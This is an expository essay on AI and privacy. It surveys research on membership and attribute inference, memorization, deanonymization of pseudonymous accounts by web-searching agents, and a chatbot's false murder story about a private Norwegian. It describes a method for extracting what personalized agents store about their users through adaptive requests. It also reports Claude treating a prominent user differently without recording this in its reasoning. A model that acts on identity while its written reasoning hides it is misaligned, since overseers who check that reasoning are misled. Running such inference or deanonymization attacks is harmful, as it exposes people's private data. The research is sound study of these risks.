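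When the user was a prominent figure in AI, Claude's confidence fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Invented colleagues of the prominent figures produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the effect comes partly from the employer and partly from the name.

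The researchers had another model check 14,066 of the trials for signs that Claude had taken note of the user. It found explicit mentions in 118, or 0.84%. But only summaries of Claude's reasoning were available, and a summary could leave out a passing remark.

A comparison of 24 models from several companies suggests that models began leaving the user out of their reasoning fairly recently. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in 64%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in less than 2%, although both still behaved differently when the user was Askell. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

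These effects are small, and Askell's is among the largest of the 280, so her figures are not typical. A model that doesn't mention the user's identity in its reasoning also isn't necessarily hiding anything. Much of the shift in confidence remained when Zhong and colleagues turned the reasoning off, which suggests that the user's identity affects the answer in a way that the written reasoning doesn't record. People can similarly be more careful around their boss without thinking "that's my boss". But a company that checks only the written reasoning could wrongly conclude that its model treats everyone alike.

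### Working backwards from an agent's choices

A model that never states the information it holds about a user may still reveal it through its actions. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider could exploit this. The paper studies assistants that keep notes or summaries about a user and deal with other people on the user's behalf. The attacker is one of those people, such as a supplier, and can send only ordinary requests.

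Suppose the attacker asks the assistant to suggest a restaurant and it picks vegetarian places, though nobody had mentioned diet. The attacker guesses that the notes describe a vegetarian and repeats the request to see whether the choice was a fluke. Then they ask for help with catering. A vegetarian menu supports the guess. If the assistant suggests a meat-heavy menu instead, the attacker drops the guess, as they would any guess contradicted by a choice the request left open.

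With at most 16 follow-up requests, this method scored 0.619 out of 1 for recovering the information the assistants held about their users. The best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. Most of the improvement came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. On a smaller sample, the full method scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281. The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it averaged 0.500 against 0.180 for the next-best method, though this test used only 20 facts per service.

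The users were mostly synthetic. The commercial services built their own notes from conversation histories, but the researchers tested each service only on facts they had confirmed it had kept. The scores therefore don't measure how much an assistant works out about its user, though they do show that hiding the notes is not enough to protect the person they describe.

The experiment also shows that correctly predicting an assistant's choices may not reveal what caused them. On Amazon's service, a rival attack predicted the choices almost as well as Li and colleagues' method did, but scored less than half as high at recovering the facts behind them. Someone could correctly predict that an assistant will keep booking vegetarian restaurants without learning whether its user avoids meat or often has lunch with a client who does.

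## Does the information have to come from the person's own data?

When a voter asks a chatbot where a local politician was born and gets the right town, the voter can't tell from the answer whether the model learned it from the council's web page or guessed. The model could guess correctly because local politicians often come from the town they represent.

This difference matters a great deal to supporters of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a model. They count only what depends on the politician's own record as a loss of privacy. They don't count the lucky guess, just as they don't count what the finding that smoking causes cancer reveals about a smoker. Applying that distinction to a real model requires finding out what the model would have done without the record.

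### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Membership inference is the most direct way to do this. The attacker first measures the model's loss on the record, which is how badly the model predicts the record's tokens. A low loss on the politician's biography proves little by itself, because any model would have a low loss on a text full of stock phrases. The attacker therefore needs to compare the loss with that of other models.

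Shokri and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017, and Carlini and colleagues developed one of its strongest versions, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), in 2022. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attacker trains many reference models that resemble the target, each on a different random part of a large dataset. Some of them train on the biography and others don't, which gives the attacker two sets of losses to compare. If the target model's loss is $\ell$, the likelihood ratio is

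$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on the biography})}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on it})}$$

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in reference models trained on the biography and 2.3 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, and the target's loss is 2.0. If the losses are normally distributed, the ratio is about 3, so this loss is about three times as likely if the developer used the biography. The attacker answers "member" whenever the ratio exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more members.

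Differential privacy caps this same ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$, so membership inference measures the kind of dependence that differential privacy limits.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an attack detects 50% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and that the developer trained on one in every 1,000 candidate records. Among 100,000 candidates there are 100 members, and the attack finds 50 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 non-members. Only 50 of its 1,049 positive answers, about 5%, are correct.

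The same attack is much more dangerous to somebody the attacker already suspects. If an employer thinks it 50% likely that an employee's file was in the training data, a positive result raises that to 98%. If all the training data came from one clinic, the employer has learned that the employee was a patient there. The Future of Privacy Forum (2019) warns that membership can reveal that people belong to "sensitive classes". This is a leak even on the view that only a person's own record matters.

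To run the test, the employer does need something close to the file, such as a copy of the employee's results from another hospital. An attacker can't use membership inference to find patients whose details they don't have.

Researchers commonly report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members. They also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

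### Test sets that gave the answer away

Training even one large language model as a reference is expensive, so most attacks on such models use only the target's own predictions. Several early papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for these attacks. According to Hayes and colleagues, other papers, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that they barely beat guessing in controlled tests.

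Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, explained most of the early success. One popular test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts, without using the language model. It found 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, and the best published attack found 43.2%. Looking only for dates in the text found 52.3%.

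They beat the published attacks on all eight test sets they examined. For one set of scientific papers, they guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This found 10.6% of the members with no false alarms, while the best attack found 5.9% with a 1% false alarm rate allowed. The published attacks may also have been detecting the age of the text, but less accurately. The word counter that matched the dashboard's probes revealed a similar mistake.

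A fairer test needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model has trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of training to create such a test. Because developers shuffle their data, the text a model processes just before a given step is the same kind of text as what comes after it. Using copies of the open Pythia models saved partway through training, the researchers tested whether six published attacks could distinguish the earlier text from the later. None did significantly better than chance on any model, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Differences of a point or two in AUC would have been too small to detect.

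Attacks do a little better on other models and kinds of data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. It matched texts from the training data with texts outside it for wording and, where possible, for quality and date, until a classifier based on word counts could no longer tell the two groups apart. The best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, also among the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Curated mathematics problems were by far the easiest texts to detect. Detection got easier as models grew to 13 billion parameters, but was no easier overall at 32 billion.

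### Training the same model twice

Weak results might mean that the attacks are poor or that there is little to detect. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters and used them to run LiRA. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over a suitable amount of text, the attack always beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model.

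Repetition mattered more than size. A small model trained once on all its data had an AUC of 0.620, and training it twice on half the data raised the AUC to 0.744. Many predictions about particular texts would have flipped if the developer had shuffled the same data differently.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the ideal comparison. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, in the same order the Allen Institute had used, but replaced a tiny share of the text with one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The Institute's own model, trained without these insertions, serves as the control.

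After the model had processed new documents just once, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 on them. But at a 1% false alarm rate it found only 3.8% of them, or 8.8% with a refined score. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, a positive result from the unrefined score would be right about 0.4% of the time. No real attacker would have the Institute's exact comparison model, though a model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well.

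The experiment also measured how much training on other documents makes a document easier to predict. Scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted became easier to predict by 0.0421 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Inserted papers were easier to predict than their partners by a further 0.0232 nats per token. By these figures, training on other people's papers made a paper more predictable than training on the paper itself did. That is roughly what HmbBfDI would expect of a model that learns general patterns. Without the paired design, though, an attacker could easily have mistaken the first effect for evidence that a paper was in the training data.

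The small effects add up across a collection. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It should therefore be easier to show that a developer used somebody's long-running blog than a single page about them, provided comparable posts exist that the developer didn't use. Individual papers were also easier to detect when they had been inserted several times. At a 1% false alarm rate, the attack caught most of them once the number of copies reached somewhere between four and eight.

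By contrast, a document's effect fades as training continues. Papers and other documents from the first 4,000 steps of the rerun kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Turning the model into a chatbot afterwards left 89% of the average effect in place.

The politician's birthplace appears on five websites in different words, which makes "membership" in the training data hard to define. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for this reason. If the developer had left out the council's page, the model might still have learned the birthplace from a newspaper. Models trained with and without the council's page would then show almost no difference, even though both had learned the birthplace. Anyone who thinks only a person's own record counts therefore has to count all five pages together,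 as with differential privacy.

### Guessing a gene from a dose

Attackers may care more about what a record contained than about whether it was in the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes a kind of attribute inference in which attackers already know part of a record and use the model to fill in the rest.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tried this with warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes. Fredrikson and colleagues used a method published by medical researchers to build a formula from the records of 2,644 patients. The formula predicts the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race and genes, among other things. Fredrikson and colleagues then used it in reverse, to infer a gene from the dose. Their hypothetical attacker knows a patient's dose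 and background but not which of three versions of a gene called VKORC1 the patient has. The attacker puts each version into the formula, compares the predicted dose with the real one, allows for how common each version is, and picks the most probable.

The attack named the correct version of the gene up to 58% of the time, while always naming the most common version would be right 36% of the time. For a second gene, the attack did no better than naming the most common version. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that such formulas put patients' privacy at risk.

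They also tried the attack on 853 patients whose records they had not used to build the formula, and it was only 3 percentage points less accurate. So about 19 of the 22 points came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose, which the formula is meant to describe.

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, argue that the outsiders were the right baseline and that Fredrikson's team drew the wrong conclusion. They compare the mistake to being impressed by an attack that guesses people's sex with 98% accuracy when all the targets are construction workers. Their principle is that a dataset can't violate the privacy of people who are not in it and are independent of those who are. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) makes the same argument about warfarin and calls the last 3 points negligible.

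There are two reasons to hesitate. Genes don't fit the independence condition well, because a brother's record is also evidence about his sister's genes. The 3 points are also an average, equal to about 80 extra correct guesses among the 2,644 patients. That is harmless if the attacker's odds improve slightly for every patient, but serious if the attacker can tell which 80 guesses to trust. Francis and Wagner themselves criticize averages for hiding such cases, citing a well-known attack on Netflix data that produced high-confidence results for only two of its 50 targets.

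Fredrikson and colleagues also built the formula with differential privacy. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 or below, the attack no longer did better on patients in the data than on other patients, and it beat the baseline by only about 5 points for the first gene. But much of that protection came from the formula describing less accurately how genes affect the dose. In simulated trials, the private versions raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by as much as 26% compared with giving everyone the same starting dose.

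### What the model adds to the statistics

Suppose a clinic trains a model on its patients' files to predict how long people will stay in hospital, and an attacker uses the model to guess who smokes.

| How the attacker guesses | Patients in the training data | Similar people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the most common answer | 60% right | 60% right |
| Uses public statistics about age and occupation | 70% right | 70% right |
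| Uses the statistics and the model | 78% right | 75% right |

The attack beats the crudest guess by 18 points for the clinic's patients. The attacker could get 10 of those points from public statistics alone. Another 5 come from patterns in the model that help just as much with people who have never been to the clinic. The last 3 depend on the patients' own records, and on the strictest view only those 3 count.

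*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) made comparisons like these with real data. Imputation corresponds to the second row of the table. In three of its four tests, two earlier attacks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

In one of their own experiments, they trained a model on Texas hospital records. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a group of 10,000, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The attacker also had complete records for some other patients. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

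| Complete records the attacker has | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack that queries the model | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack that reads the model's neurons | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The last attack looks for neurons that are more active when a record says the patient is Hispanic, much as a probe would. When the attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model added little. With only 50, imputation identified Hispanic patients no better than picking at random, while half of the patients picked by reading the neurons were Hispanic.

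Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk was about the same for people outside the training data, so the model was mainly revealing patterns in the population. They also found that differentially private training did not prevent this. They consider it a privacy risk when a model lets somebody guess more accurately about a person, whether or not that person was in the data, and they disagree with those who dismiss inferences from population patterns as mere science.

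Real attackers seldom have perfect statistics, so *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes "ideal" imputation, which assumes such statistics, from "practical" imputation, which uses data that differ somewhat from the training data. In three occupational groups where the sensitive attribute was closely related to the rest of the record, attacks on the model did better than practical imputation. In two of those groups, ideal imputation did about as well as the attacks.

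Researchers now often build the comparison into their tests. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) checks whether an attacker learns more from a synthetic version of a dataset than from other data about the same population. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares the target model with an otherwise identical one trained on different data.

The right comparison depends on who is asking. A patient deciding whether to let the clinic use her file should compare the model with one trained without her file, a difference of 3 points. A neighbor who has never been to the clinic could object to it publishing any model, so the neighbor's comparison is with no published model, and the difference is 5 points. The retired teacher is in the same position as the neighbor if the chatbot's developer had none of her records.

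### Getting the training text back

Occasionally a model reproduces a record from its training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which attackers extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive, and later researchers reconstructed certain books almost completely. Extraction is easier with larger models and with text that appears more often in the training data.

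In the usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. One attempt misses passages that come out only now and then. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a set of auditing tools, therefore also measures the probability $q$ that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of getting the passage at least once in $n$ attempts is

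$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 5%, 45 attempts give a 90% chance.

A text can leave a detectable trace in a model without being extractable. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A model can reproduce text it has not memorized, so treating reproduction as proof of memorization is the opposite mistake. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a published method to find a prompt that made Llama 2 produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. With the same method, they also got it to produce something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training ended. They conclude that researchers should always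 run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data.

They did this for OLMo 2 32B with passages from Wikipedia. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it correctly continued 7.54% of the passages in its training data. The rate for articles written later was about 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so ordinary prediction could explain a much smaller share.

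A birthplace is usually far shorter than ten tokens, so one right answer about the politician is weak evidence that the model remembers anything from the council's page. A researcher could ask the same question about many similar politicians whose biographies first appeared after training. If the model named their birthplaces correctly just as often, it would probably be guessing from the name of the town.

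To measure how much of a book Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce each 50-token passage. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding quotations from older works. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Yet 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, and some memorized passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract at a thousand attempts a second.

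The part of the novel that is memorized but not extractable does not fit neatly into either view. The model responds to it differently than to the same author's later prose, so "general patterns" does not fully describe what training left behind. But nobody could get the text out of the model by prompting. Researchers detected the memorization only because they had the book and could check its words against the model's probabilities, and they learned that the model had trained on text they already had. A supporter of the retrieval view could reasonably say that the model contains the 12.3% and only a trace of the rest.

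### How much room a model has

Another approach is to measure how much a model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data. Such data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing particular examples. As they added data, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

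Other measurements differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 bits with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train to customize a model. Capacity evidently depends on what the model has to store and how researchers train it.

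Even at the highest figure, a model can't keep a copy of everything it was trained on. The smallest OLMo 2 model has roughly a billion parameters, and its developer first trained it on 4 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 1,100 tokens. A 500-token biography would get less than half a bit, which isn't enough to answer a yes-or-no question about its subject.

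Models don't divide their capacity equally among texts, as the difference between *The Da Vinci Code* and *Killer Instinct* shows. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) similarly points out that earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences are averages for particular models, datasets and methods, so they can't settle whether a model memorized a given text.

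Morris and colleagues also found that once a model's capacity is full, the model starts to generalize and memorizes less about particular examples. This supports the patterns view for most people who appear in the training data once, but gives it much less support for someone who appears often. Picking one town out of a thousand takes about ten bits, so 3.6 billion bits could hold about 360 million birthplaces if the model stored nothing else.

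## Can a model pick out a particular person and describe them correctly?

Even a model that can store hundreds of millions of birthplaces helps the voter only if it matches the right one to the right politician. Describing a person whose name the user supplies is a different ability from working out who somebody is when they have not given their name, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

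### What eight models say about a name

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, using 50 attributes such as residence, eye color and mother's name. Companies that sell access to a model don't usually let outsiders measure the probability it assigns to a particular sentence, so the researchers had the models complete sentences whose last word was cut off. For Harry Potter's residence, one prompt would end in "Ho", the start of "Hogwarts", and others in random pairs of letters. They used up to five wordings of each sentence, and also ran versions with "this person" in place of the name to discount answers the model would give about anybody.

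Staufer and Morehouse called a model confident when its completions converged on one answer. Confidence was high for famous people and lower for invented ones. Accuracy varied a lot between models on a measure that combines how many answers were right with how many of the true facts they covered. Grok-3 scored 0.54 out of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.47, and the much smaller Ministral 8B scored 0.16. The models did best on gender, native language and date of birth, and worst on net worth and step-parents.

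The dates of birth are the best evidence that models attach facts to individuals, because a birthday is hard to guess from a name. At least 83% of the dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave for famous people counted as correct. This was easier than recalling exact dates unaided, because the prompts included the first two digits and a program accepted answers that were close enough to the truth. Still, a model probably couldn't do so well without having learned something about these particular people.

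A model can also be consistent and wrong. Many of the models kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone numbers.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that prominent names can bias a model's judgments even when nobody asks the model who the person is. The study gave public figures' names to invented profiles and had models evaluate them, as an employer might when screening staff.

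### Looking yourself up

Staufer and Morehouse then let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o associated with their own names. Each participant picked three attributes, entered the true answers and judged the model's guesses. Participants said 45% of the top guesses were right, but the figure varied widely by attribute.

| Attribute | Top guess right | Participant said it was online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
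| Sexual orientation | 84% | 44% |
| Eye color | 72% | 33% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 0% | 19% |

This looks much more like guessing than recalling facts about the participants. Most of those who checked their occupation said it was online, yet GPT-4o almost never got it right. Its answers were right 50% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it didn't. Answers were slightly less accurate for participants with rare names than for those with common names (46% against 50%). If the model had been recalling web pages about them, a rare name should have helped, because there would be fewer namesakes to confuse them with.

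Staufer and Morehouse found that GPT-4o was often right about blue eyes too, which is some evidence against simple guessing, since a model that always named the most common color would say brown. But their method weakens this evidence, because the prompts for a blue-eyed participant included the fragment "bl". As the researchers describe the random fragments, each contained a vowel, so none of them could be "bl", "br" or "gr". The prompts therefore contained "bl" only when the true answer began with it. Discounting the answers for "this person" should cancel some of this help, but it is unclear how much. A cleaner check would keep the fragments and swap the participants' names. If GPT-4o still answered "blue", its answer did not depend on the name.

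Eight participants checked GPT-4o's answer to how many people they had killed, and seven said it was right. The models in the earlier test answered zero about 80% of the time, so the seven correct answers probably reflect how rare killers are rather than anything GPT-4o had learned about those participants.

Longer texts give a model more chances to go wrong. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), a researcher checked a machine-written autobiography of herself against her own records. The model had made false claims about her medical treatment and invented two named people. She alone judged the most important items, though few others could have done so.

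A model with web search can read about a person instead of relying on its weights. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested AI agents on compiling profiles of scholars, who were chosen because so much about them is online. People checked every fact. For the agent built for the study, about 92% of the facts were true and about the right scholar when it used GPT-4o, and 79% when it used GPT-4.1. Human experts made no errors.

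### Recognizing a name without knowing the person

A chatbot would invent less about private people if it declined to describe anyone it had learned nothing about. Ministral may do something like this, since its confidence fell to nearly zero for the invented names. Staufer and Morehouse took the drop as a sign of a deliberate safeguard.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a mechanism inside Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). For athletes, films, cities and songs, they found directions in the activations that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. Steering along these directions could make the chat version refuse questions about known entities, or make up facts about unknown ones that it would otherwise have refused to discuss.

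So the signal that a name is familiar is at least partly separate from the facts about the person. If the signal activates by mistake for a private individual, the model may describe somebody it has learned almost nothing about.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether that happened to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, the reply was that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the reply, he had been convicted of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

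None of this happened. According to the complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him, he has never been accused of any crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and noyb describes the real age gap between them as "eerily similar" to the one in the story.

The true details make the story more disturbing, but it's unclear where they came from. ChatGPT may have learned them from a web page about the family, or it may have guessed. Trondheim is a plausible guess because it is one of Norway's largest cities. Three sons would be harder to guess. However, people have less reason to complain about an invented story that gets nothing right, so the cases that become public will contain more coincidences than invented stories usually do. Someone with access to that version of ChatGPT could have tested whether it was guessing by asking it about several hundred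 other private Norwegians and counting how often it got the hometown right.

noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen, and suggested a fine. The Irish Data Protection Commission has since become the lead authority. noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, and the last entry in its log dates from June 2025. An older complaint, described in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, also concerns inaccurate statements by ChatGPT, and it was still pending in December 2025.

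### Can a false statement be information about somebody?

Knowledge has to be true, so ChatGPT can't have known that Holmen was a murderer. But a false statement about a person can still be personal data under the GDPR. We can infer this from Article 5(1)(d), on which noyb relies, because it requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that is inaccurate.

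The law has good reason to differ from philosophers here, because a rule that covered only true statements would give the least protection to the people a model describes most inaccurately. Neighbors who read that Holmen killed his children may shun him whether or not it is true.

It is harder to say what OpenAI should correct. The answer on Holmen's screen was plainly about him, but the weights may never have contained the story. On the retrieval view, the model held a false story about him if everyone who typed in his name got the same murders. If the next user got a different crime, or none, the model held only a tendency to invent things. HmbBfDI, the Hamburg regulator, applies people's rights only to the output, so on its view OpenAI might satisfy Holmen with a filter, but noyb wants OpenAI to change the model itself.

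Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, defined personal data in a model as any factual association between a person, a property and a value that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it. The murders falsely attributed to Holmen would probably not meet that definition, because they are not facts. Staufer and Morehouse later recommended that the definition cover any answer a model gives consistently about a person, correct or not. They would exclude unstable guesses and give people no right to have them corrected or erased.

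That exclusion makes sense for a claim about eye color but not for an accusation of murder. noyb's complaint documents a single answer in a single conversation. If the model would have answered differently the next day, the exclusion would leave Holmen with no right to have the answer erased, even though one reader is enough to start a rumor. Consistent answers are good evidence that a model has learned something about a person, but consistency is a poor measure of how much a false claim can hurt them.

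### Traits from unsigned text

Identifying a person who writes under a pseudonym usually starts with guesses about their traits, because the model has no name to work with. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer details such as location, occupation and income from Reddit comments. They compared the models' answers with what human investigators could work out from the same comments, and found that larger models did better.

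*Language Models Model Us* instead compared GPT-3.5's guesses with what the writers had said about themselves on a dating site. The model was right about gender 86% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored about 50%. It also beat that baseline for ethnicity (82% against 60%) and education (79% against 56%). It did worse than the baseline for sexual orientation, scoring 67% when always answering "straight" would have scored 93%.

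Much simpler programs can pick up some of these signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted over a million Reddit comments into embeddings and trained basic classifiers to predict traits that the writers had stated elsewhere on the site. On a score that weights each answer equally, the classifiers beat always guessing the most common answer by an average of about 0.25 for gender and for living in the US, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for personality types.

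These gains are smaller than they look. If half the writers are women, always answering "man" scores 0.33 on this measure, so a gain of 0.25 brings the classifier to 0.58, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Agarwalla and Sayer also ran the full test only on combinations of trait and forum that had looked promising in earlier trials, which probably raised the averages. Some comments revealed the trait directly, for example by mentioning that the writer was "a single male". The study shows that ordinary comments contain some information about their writers, but anyone who relied on a single comment would often be wrong.

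### How three ordinary facts can single someone out

Traits that each fit thousands of people may fit only one person in combination. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

A rough calculation shows why. Among 340 million Americans, a woman shares her gender with about 170 million people. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 = 29,200 possible birth dates, and she shares hers with over 11,000 people. Suppose she also shares her ZIP code with 7,999 others. Birth date and gender together have 58,400 possible combinations, so the chance that none of those neighbors has the same combination as she does is

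$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{7{,}999} \approx 0.87$$

ZIP codes vary a lot in size, so the close match with Sweeney's figure is partly luck. The point still holds because there are far more combinations than people in a typical ZIP code.

This works only if the facts are right. GPT-3.5 guesses gender correctly 86% of the time. If a model guessed five traits with that accuracy and its errors were independent, all five guesses would be right only 47% of the time. An attacker who ruled out everyone who didn't match all five would usually be left with nobody or the wrong person. Comparing whole profiles and allowing some mismatches is safer.

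### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A model may recognize a very prolific writer outright. *Language Models Model Us* mentions that an early version of GPT-4 identified the blogger Gwern as the writer of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. Most people have published far too little for that, so an attacker who wants to identify them has to search.

Lermen and colleagues gave this task to AI agents that could search the web. They used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real identities were known because they had linked their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent then tried to identify the person. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). In nearly all the other cases,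 it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people who really had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, and the researchers picked 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of those correct but could not confirm this independently because the scientists' names were not public.

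An agent that names someone only when it has good evidence has a better claim to know who that person is than GPT-4o has to know a stranger's eye color.

The web has no fixed list of candidates, so Lermen and colleagues ran further tests with known pools. In one, they started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's Hacker News accounts. A language model turned each account's posts into a short biography. They then converted the biographies into embeddings and found the 100 nearest to each LinkedIn profile. One model picked the most likely candidate, and a stronger one checked the match and gave a confidence level. An attacker can increase precision, but reduce recall, by accepting only matches above a chosen confidence level.

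The other two tests split a Reddit user's comments in two and checked whether the attack could match the halves. In one, the halves came from different film forums, and the attack used only opinions about films. In the other, they came from periods at least a year apart.

| What the attack had to match | People to find | Candidate accounts | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45% |
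| Film opinions on one forum to those on others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Earlier Reddit comments to later ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third |

On the LinkedIn test, an older method that compared lists of employers, schools and similar details found 0.1% of the people. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model weigh the candidates. A separate experiment on pool size gives 33% instead of 45% for the full pool. Larger pools protected people less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

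How much people had written mattered more. In the film test, also at 90% precision, the attack found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

All these figures probably overstate the danger to careful users. People who link to their LinkedIn page may reveal more in their posts than people trying to stay anonymous. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one do. The models may also have trained on some of the posts.

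Besides, every person in these tests had a matching account to find. In practice many won't. Let $\pi$ be the share who do, $r$ the share of those people whom the attack identifies correctly, $m$ the share of them whom it matches to the wrong account, and $f$ the share of people without a match for whom it names an account anyway. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}$$

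As with membership inference, false alarms can swamp the correct answers when $\pi$ is small.

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their attack could find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. That would require $f$ to be about one in a million. They measured $f$ on only 5,000 people without a match, so the result must mean that the attack made no false identifications among them at its strictest setting. That is also compatible with an $f$ of one in 10,000, in which case only about 8% of the attack's answers would be right. The claim may be true, but a far larger test would be needed to show it.

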